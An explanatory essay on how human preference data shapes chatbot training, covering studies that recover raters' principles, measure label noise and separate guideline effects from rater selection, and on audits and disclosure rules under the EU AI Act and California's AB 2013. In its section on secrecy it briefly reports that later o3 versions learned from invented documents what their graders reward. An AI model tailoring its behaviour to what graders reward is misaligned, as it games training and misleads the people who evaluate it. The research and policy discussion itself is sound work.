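The datasets sometimes showed opposite preferences. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. Among Chatbot Arena users, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, often because the other response gave the user something unsafe. A reward model trained on the Arena votes learned this preference and picked the safer response only 8.9% of the time on a test where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests.

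Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover written rules instead. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method starts with a list of principles, called a constitution, and has an AI judge apply them. Findeis and colleagues start with the choices and look for the list of at most n principles that maximizes:

agreement(original choices, choices of an AI judge that follows the principles)

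Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and the researchers count how often it gives the recorded choice, gives the opposite one or doesn't apply.
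5. They keep the principles with the best balance of right over wrong, and drop those that rarely apply.

They first tried this on 30 artificial pairs built from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles were often close to the original rules. They then derived principles from 65 pairs of human choices in the AlpacaEval dataset and tested them on another 65. The principles didn't improve the AI judge's agreement with the raters, because the judge already shared most of their preferences. When the researchers reversed all the human choices, the judge's agreement with them rose from 27% without principles to 66% with them. The method can therefore recover a standard that the judge wouldn't apply on its own, but when the judge already agrees with the raters, high agreement isn't evidence that the recovered principles are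 right.

Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious principles on about 13,000 pairs. Where it applied, "Prefer the overly lengthy response" matched 57.1% of choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. "Prefer a numbered list" matched 71.6% in PRISM, though it applied to only 17.7% of pairs.

Principles recovered from preference data may never have appeared in any document, even though they look a lot like leaked guidelines. Findeis and colleagues warn that their method doesn't show why anyone chose a response, and that several sets of principles may explain the same data equally well.

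### When principles conflict

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measures how raters' choices relate to a fixed list of principles. The 21 principles come from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew its principles from members of the public. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one better followed each principle, or answered that neither did.

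The pairs fall into three groups. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different responses, and indifference if no principle favours either. Conflict occurred in only 15% to 20% of pairs.

In one case where two principles conflicted, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some to apply for a job as a lawyer. One reply offered to fix the résumé, and the other asked whether it was bad because the user hadn't done the things on it. The rater preferred the second. GPT-4o judged the first more helpful and the second better for the common good.

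Buyl and colleagues then calculate three quantities. What they call arbitrariness is how often raters go against a consensus:

arbitrariness = P(rater rejects the favoured response, given a consensus)

The supremacy of principle c over principle d is how often raters side with c when the two conflict:

supremacy of c over d = P(rater agrees with c, given that c and d disagree)

Finally, each principle gets a priority weight w, chosen so that σ(w_c − w_d) best matches the supremacy of c over d across all pairs of principles. The fit counts a pair more heavily if its principles conflict often. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to principles instead of responses. If raters sided with "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in 75% of conflicts, that result alone would put the weight for "avoid harm" about 1.1 above the weight for "be helpful".

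| Who chose | Arbitrariness, Anthropic's harmlessness data | Arbitrariness, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Two reward models trained on the raters' choices | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |

"Arbitrariness" is a harsh name for the raters' 28.9%. Anthropic had largely let them interpret harm for themselves, so a rater who went against these 21 principles wasn't breaking a rule. GPT-4o almost never departed from the consensus because the consensus was built from its own judgments. Claude departed from it 9.3% of the time, which suggests that some of those judgments were debatable. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 don't favor either response. The 28.9% is therefore the rate at which raters departed from GPT-4o's reading of one list of principles, and it includes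 both carelessness and reasonable disagreement.

In Anthropic's data, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, though no principle won every conflict. Buyl and colleagues' free speech principle tells the AI not to censor even harmful or offensive content. This part of the dataset was about avoiding harm, so raters who did what Anthropic asked would often have overruled that principle. The researchers nonetheless find it alarming that free speech, a fundamental right, ranks so low.

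The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well. On Anthropic's data, they put 14% and 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the raters. For the two language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, which Buyl and colleagues take as a sign that the training may not pass on raters' priorities. However, the figures were already 69% and 39% before that training, so it hardly changed how the models judged responses. The researchers asked the models which of two responses was better and didn't examine what the models wrote themselves, so the result doesn't show how much the training changed their own responses.

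### Wrong labels or hard choices?

Another approach is to look for wrong labels. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight highly ranked reward models to score the responses in Anthropic's 2022 data and counted how many models' scores matched each recorded choice.

| Reward models that agreed with the rater | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data |
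|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% |

Across both parts, about 26% of the labels had the agreement of fewer than half the reward models. This doesn't mean that 26% of the labels are wrong. To find the reasons for the disagreements, Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 of the pairs again and explain their choices. Unlike the original raters, these three could answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

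Some of the original labels were clear mistakes. For a prompt asking what to buy a dog for Christmas, one response suggested a bed and toys, and the other suggested asking the dog. The original rater preferred the second. Among the labels that all eight reward models and most of the new raters disagreed with, 64% were mistakes of this kind. But the labels that all eight models disagreed with make up only 7.1% of the data, so clear mistakes among them account for at most about 4.5% of all labels.

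Most of the other disagreements had different causes. In many harmlessness pairs, both responses were bad (for example, both explained how to cheat in an exam), but the original raters still had to pick one. When the new raters disagreed among themselves, it was usually because they had different thresholds (37%), used different criteria (29%) or were judging questions that depended on the user's tastes (28%). Mistakes accounted for 2%.

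Yeh and colleagues then reversed the labels that no reward model supported and removed harmlessness pairs with low support. GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts. The cleaning probably removed real mistakes, but it also moved the data towards the standard of the reward models, which developers often train on choices made by other AI models.

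*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) estimated how noisy preference datasets were by adding noise to their labels. With 30% of the labels reversed, reward models trained on Anthropic's data kept 79% to 93% of their accuracy, while those trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written labels, kept 93% to 95%. The reward models' confidence also fell faster with Anthropic's data, which suggests that its labels were already noisier. But the paper also found that the two responses in Anthropic's pairs were much more alike, and the same uncertainty can come from careless rating of easy choices or from careful raters choosing between nearly equal responses.

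### Three causes of the same 70%

The same difficulty applies to values. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs, each with a plain answer, a cautious answer and one rater's choice. The cautious answer won 700 times. At least three different procedures could have led to this:

- Every rater followed a guideline to choose the cautious answer when a question involved a risk to health or money, and the plain one otherwise. There were 700 risky questions.
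- The guidelines didn't mention caution, but the qualification test favoured cautious people. Seven in ten of the admitted raters always chose the cautious answer, and the others never did.
- Raters ignored caution and chose the more accurate answer. The cautious answer happened to be more accurate in 700 pairs.

A developer who wanted plainer answers would have to rewrite the guideline in the first case, recruit different raters in the second and generate better plain answers in the third. Someone with only the prompts, responses and choices might not know which to recommend. If the 700 risky questions were also the ones where the cautious answer was more accurate, the first and third cases would produce identical data.

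Selection would leave a fainter trace, because the winner would depend on who happened to judge the pair and not on the text. But careless raters would also make choices harder to predict from the text. A few more fields would help a great deal:

| What the developer also records | Guideline | Selected raters | Response pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made each choice | Every rater chooses caution about 70% of the time | Some always choose it, others never | Every rater chooses it about 70% of the time |
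| A second rater's choice on the same pair | Always the same | The same 58% of the time | Always the same |
| Guideline version and date | Choices change when the rule takes effect | No change at that date | No change at that date |
| Gold-item results, including failed candidates | Few candidates fail because of caution | Failed candidates mostly prefer plain answers | Failures have nothing to do with caution |

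Real data would be harder to interpret. Dates can mislead if the developer changes the language model and the guidelines in the same week, so the developer should also record which model wrote each response. A practice round with feedback both selects and teaches raters, and separating the two effects would require the answers they gave before the feedback. Showing the same rater a pair twice wouldn't distinguish these three cases, but it would help rule out carelessness.

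In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. The penalty is therefore weak evidence of hostility to environmentalism, especially since 75% of the participants described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. These pairs could still mislead a reward model into penalizing the subject where it does matter.

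Community Alignment also records who made each choice, so the researchers could see how individual participants differed from the average. Participants generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Without participant identifiers, that minority's choices would have been hard to distinguish from noise.

If several raters judge the same items, an analyst can also calculate how often each rater disagrees with the others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* for 46 datasets of individual ratings, though not of preferences between responses. For each text a rater judged, they calculated the share of other raters who gave a different rating, then averaged these shares for each rater. The 15 prediction methods they tested generally did worse on raters who often disagreed with others. The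 standards of unusual raters are therefore likely to be the hardest to recover, even when the data include rater identifiers.

### Can open data stand in for private data?

Shen and colleagues note that technical reports on leading models stress the quality of preference data but give few or no details about it. Buyl and colleagues studied only two datasets, partly because so little preference data is openly available. Most of the work described here relies at least partly on the data Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant.

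That dataset is direct evidence about the models trained on it, of which Buyl and colleagues counted more than 240. It is much weaker evidence about the private data behind current models. Its raters had loose instructions and judged the output of early models, which is one reason both responses were so often bad. Developers have since hired more specialists and handed many comparisons to AI judges. Each entry also contains little more than two responses and a choice, so most of the checks in the table above are impossible.

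Newer open datasets are richer, but they differ too much for any one of them to represent human preferences in general. If Chatbot Arena users mark down refusals and Anthropic's raters marked down compliance with harmful requests, an outsider can't guess how raters judged refusals in a private dataset without knowing who they were and what the developer told them, which is the information the outsider was hoping to recover.

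The methods apply to private data better than the findings do. Most need only prompts, responses and choices, so a developer could run them on its own records, add the missing fields and publish the results without releasing any conversations.

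## What would an outside audit need, and who must disclose it?

An outside auditor can't separate the effect of guidelines from the effect of rater selection using preference data alone. That requires changing one and keeping everything else the same. The auditor could do this by hiring new raters, if the developer supplied its guidelines and enough records to recreate its selection process.

### Two pools of raters, two versions of the guidelines

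The auditor recruits applicants in the same way as the developer and gives every applicant the developer's qualification test. The auditor then forms two pools of raters, one sampled at random from all applicants and the other sampled at random from those who passed. Within each pool, the auditor randomly assigns half the raters to the developer's current guidelines and half to an alternative, such as the previous version or a copy without the passages on caution. All four groups label the same pairs of responses.

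Next, the auditor trains a reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same base model and using the same settings. The four models then score new pairs in which values conflict, such as the earlier pair about investing savings in a friend's restaurant. Pairs with an obviously wrong answer would be less useful, because all four models should reject that answer.

The results might look like these invented figures, which give the share of new pairs in which the reward model scored the cautious response higher.

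| | Alternative guidelines | Current guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45% | 60% |
| Applicants who passed the test | 60% | 65% |

Here the current guidelines add 15 points among all applicants but only 5 among those who passed, because the test had already favoured cautious people. An auditor who studied only the developer's approved raters would find the 5-point effect and might conclude that the developer's procedures hardly mattered, even though the test and the guidelines together moved the result by 20 points.

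This audit measures the effect only on the reward model. To measure the effect on a chatbot, the auditor would have to run reinforcement learning with each reward model, preferably on the developer's own language model. Released chatbots may also learn from AI judges, automatic checks and users' ratings, so the audit would show what effect the rating procedure can have, but not how much of a particular chatbot's behaviour results from it.

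### How many raters would it take?

Suppose the current guidelines raise the share of labels favouring the cautious response from 60% to 70%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of labels needed under each version of the guidelines:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

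The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, the 0.84 to the 80% chance, and 0.65 is the average of the two shares.

The formula treats every label as independent, but labels from the same rater tend to be alike. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of labels per rater, and ρ is the within-rater correlation. It measures how much more alike one person's labels are than labels from different people. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. The auditor then needs about 1,229 labels under each version, from about 25 raters.

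The size of the shift, the number of labels per rater and the correlation are all assumptions. A small pilot could replace the guess about the correlation, which makes a large difference:

| Shift to detect | Assumed correlation | Labels per version | Raters per version, at 50 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 0.01 | 531 | 11 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.05 | 1,229 | 25 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.10 | 2,101 | 43 |
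| 60% to 65% | 0.05 | 5,075 | 102 |

Each additional label from the same rater adds less information. At a correlation of 0.05, one rater can never supply more information than 20 independent labels would, so the audit needs at least 18 raters per version, however many labels each provides. Training a reward model takes far more labels than detecting the shift does. If 20 raters label 500 pairs each, the auditor has 10,000 labels for training, but they are worth only about 385 independent labels for measuring how the guidelines shift choices.

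Twenty-five raters per version, or 50 in total split between the two pools, are enough to estimate the guidelines' average effect. To detect that the guidelines shift labels ten points more in one pool than in the other, the auditor would need about four times as many raters, or 200, because the auditor would be comparing two differences, each based on only half the raters.

The raters also need to judge many different pairs, because a thousand labels on ten pairs mostly provide information about those ten. If everyone using one version of the guidelines trains in the same session, the auditor can't separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the trainer. Several sessions per version would solve this.

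### The records an auditor would need

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Every version of the guidelines, with dates, including manuals written by vendors | Which rules applied to a given label, and whether choices changed when the rules did |
| Qualification-test items and pass rates | Which answers kept applicants out |
| Gold answers, who set them and why | Whether an answer was a fact, an expert's opinion or the company's preference |
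| Feedback to raters, including chat messages and notes from calibration sessions | Standards that the developer taught but never wrote into the guidelines |
| Raters and labels that the developer removed, with reasons | Whether quality control also removed a point of view |
| The pool's countries, languages, occupations and vendors, and the number of labels from each rater | Whom the data could represent, and whether a few people dominate it |

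An auditor could use some of these records to answer questions without recruiting new raters. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants failed the qualification test. The auditor could rescore their tests, counting only items with a factual answer and keeping the same pass mark. If 200 of the 300 would have passed, the test kept most of them out because of their taste.

The auditor could also restore the deleted labels and retrain the reward model to see whether removing inconsistent raters changes it. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, removing such raters made harm ratings stricter. A developer that had kept its deleted labels could do this test with one more training run.

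Written records mostly show what the developer intended, so an auditor should interview raters too. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, 87% of whom said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, people with grievances may have been more likely to respond, and the respondents' work included more than comparing chatbot responses. But an auditor who read only the developer's training manual wouldn't find the problem. Non-disclosure agreements, which the survey's organizers say can discourage workers from acting together, would need an exception for auditors.

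### Templates for documentation

Researchers have proposed standard documents that would cover part of this list. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, has a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, who did the work, and what those workers were paid. A datasheet could record that a developer removed some labels and whether it kept the originals.

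*CrowdWorkSheets*, which Mark Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, deals more directly with raters. Its questions cover which parts of a task are subjective, how the developer chose and tested the wording of the instructions, whose perspectives it sought or left out, and how it defined quality. They also cover whether the developer studied patterns of disagreement and will release each rater's labels separately. An honest definition of quality would help an auditor tell whether raters were supposed to judge what was true or match the company's preferences.

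Both templates produce a written description, usually at the time of release. But guidelines for preference data can change every few weeks, and an auditor can't regrade a qualification test from a paragraph about it. So the templates would help most as an index to dated records that the developer keeps. They are also voluntary, and a company could fill one in with sentences too general to check.

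### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation that covers training methods, important design choices, and how they obtained and selected their data. For models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, the documentation must also describe alignment and fine-tuning. The Act doesn't mention rater guidelines, so a developer could describe RLHF in general terms and leave the guidelines out.

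The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. On its standard documentation form, developers describe how they obtained their data, including the methods and resources they used for annotation. A thorough answer might describe the annotation guidelines, but developers don't have to attach them.

Few people would see what a developer writes in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Some items go to companies that build on the developer's models. Others go to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities, but only when the AI Office requests them and states a legal basis and purpose. All recipients must keep the information confidential. The AI Office can also request further information that it needs to check compliance, so it could probably obtain rater guidelines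 if it had a reason to.

The Act also requires a public summary of training data. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the summary should list the main data collections and describe other sources in narrative form. A developer could meet this requirement by mentioning that it used human preference data. The template is mainly for copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest in what went into a model, and it has no field for what the developer told its raters.

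California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets online. The summary must address "twelve enumerated topics", according to a court description quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include where the data came from, whether the developer cleaned it and why, and what types of labels it used for labelled data. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers preference data. But a developer could comply by stating that its labels record which response a person preferred.

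| Duty | Does it cover rater instructions? | Who sees the information | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Not by name, though annotation methods are on the Code's form | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Open-source models without systemic risk |
| EU information for companies building on the model | No | Those companies | Open-source models without systemic risk |
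| EU public summary | No | Everyone | No open-source exemption, but older models have more time |
| California AB 2013 | No, only types of labels | Everyone | Systems solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies |

The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and penalties became possible a year later. Models already on the EU market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the required summary, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025).

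AB 2013 is in force, but xAI has sued to block it. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule before the end of the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). Even if California wins, the law won't require developers to publish their guidelines.

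### What companies disclose by choice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these concern people who create or label data: where the developer gets the data, what instructions it gives the workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers also changed most of the indicators and some of the companies scored.

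OpenAI scored zero on all three labour indicators for its o3 model, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the same index, records "Not disclosed" for each. Anthropic also scored zero on all three for Claude 4, although it had published its wellbeing standards for crowd workers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* explains that Anthropic's earlier research described its RLHF instructions, but the scorers couldn't tell whether the company still used them. Dating the instructions and naming the models they applied to might have been enough.

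Google mentioned "human preference and tool-use data" in its submission but didn't earn the point for explaining how it acquired its data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. Meta earned the point for data instructions in 2024, when CRFM's transparency index assessed Llama 2, but not for Llama 4.

IBM scored 95 overall, the highest in the index's history. But Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM received the point for instructions because the company had created no new human-generated data for the model. A company can therefore earn this point without publishing any guidelines.

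A company that publishes its instructions may still leave out what raters read. The indicator covers only what the developer tells its data source, which may be a vendor. In OpenAI's 2019 project, Scale taught the raters, so OpenAI could have earned the point by publishing its instructions to Scale without revealing what Scale taught. A developer can also earn the point for labour practices by disclosing that it doesn't know them. None of the 100 indicators covers qualification tests, gold answers or removed raters, so a developer could get a perfect score without disclosing enough for the audit.

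Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before. Wan and colleagues argue that much of the variation in disclosure comes from companies' choices, because some disclosed almost everything and others almost nothing under the same market conditions. That argument is weaker for rater guidelines, since the most open company had no raters and therefore no guidelines to disclose.

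### Reasons for secrecy

Publishing the items in a live qualification test would let applicants memorize the answers without learning to judge responses. Publishing the guidelines carries less of this risk, because raters have to read them anyway. A developer could publish retired items, pass rates and the name of the team that set the answers, while showing current items only to an auditor.

Published rater guidelines could end up in training data, and a model could learn from them what its graders reward, as later versions of o3 did from Højmark and colleagues' invented documents. Nobody has shown that this happens with rater guidelines, and developers could filter them out, but the risk is a reason to be careful about publishing details such as which mistakes raters usually miss.

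Google told the index that disclosing its training data and how it was acquired could help attackers poison the data. This is a serious concern when the disclosure lists websites that anyone can edit. It applies less to rater guidelines, because an attacker would have to be hired as a rater to exploit them, and raters see the guidelines anyway.

Companies also consider this information commercially valuable. In its responses to the index, Anthropic described the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary. xAI argued in its lawsuit that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). Good guidelines can take experts months to write, and a rival could copy published ones for free.

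Publishing guidelines a year or two after the developer replaces them would reduce that loss, but outsiders would learn about a harmful rule only after it had shaped a model. Guidelines also mix trade secrets with choices that affect the public. A clever way to train raters to check code might deserve protection. Hiding a rule about how a chatbot should discuss racism is harder to justify, because users can't properly judge the chatbot's answers without knowing that someone chose the slant.

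California makes a similar argument for AB 2013. Its attorney general told the appeals court that the law gives consumers facts that help them choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Lawfare says the court's decision may also affect how judges treat other AI transparency laws. Publishing rater guidelines would be a factual disclosure, since it would only reveal what the company told its raters. A company might still object to it more strongly than to publishing dataset summaries, because guidelines contain opinions about what makes a good answer.

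Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold some records. In a pool of 25 raters, a table of countries and occupations could identify the only nurse from Kenya. Developers can merge small categories and replace names with codes. But they should keep the same code on all of a rater's labels, or the auditor can't calculate the within-rater correlation or notice if a few people supplied most of the data.

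Users have more to lose, because preference data can contain their conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that contractors on Project Lily can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI automatically filters out personal information but acknowledges that the filter can miss some. Giving the same conversations to an auditor would let more people read them. Constantin also reports a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that a company's duty to inform people doesn't depend on whether the recipient of their data can identify them. By that reasoning, removing European users' names wouldn't excuse a developer from telling them about an audit.

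The auditor can avoid most of this problem in the main experiment by using prompts from volunteers. Restoring deleted labels is harder because the auditor needs the original conversations. For that work, the developer could run the auditor's code on its own computers and hand over only the results, once the auditor had checked that the code ran on the complete records.

### Access for auditors without full publication

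Many of these objections concern publication, so confidential access would answer them. The AI Act already offers a partial example. Under confidentiality rules, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, but only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. A researcher studying whether a qualification test had made a chatbot more cautious would have no right to the records.

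Voluntary access also appears to be rare. One indicator in the 2025 index measures whether any financially independent outsider has direct access to the training data. Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, scored zero on that indicator and on the four others about the data's properties.

Confidential access requires the public to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't see. A developer that chooses and pays the auditor could also choose someone unlikely to embarrass it. The contract should let the auditor publish the design, the sample sizes, the results and a list of any records the developer withheld. The developer could correct factual errors and ask the auditor to remove genuine secrets, but it shouldn't be able to stop publication because it dislikes the result.
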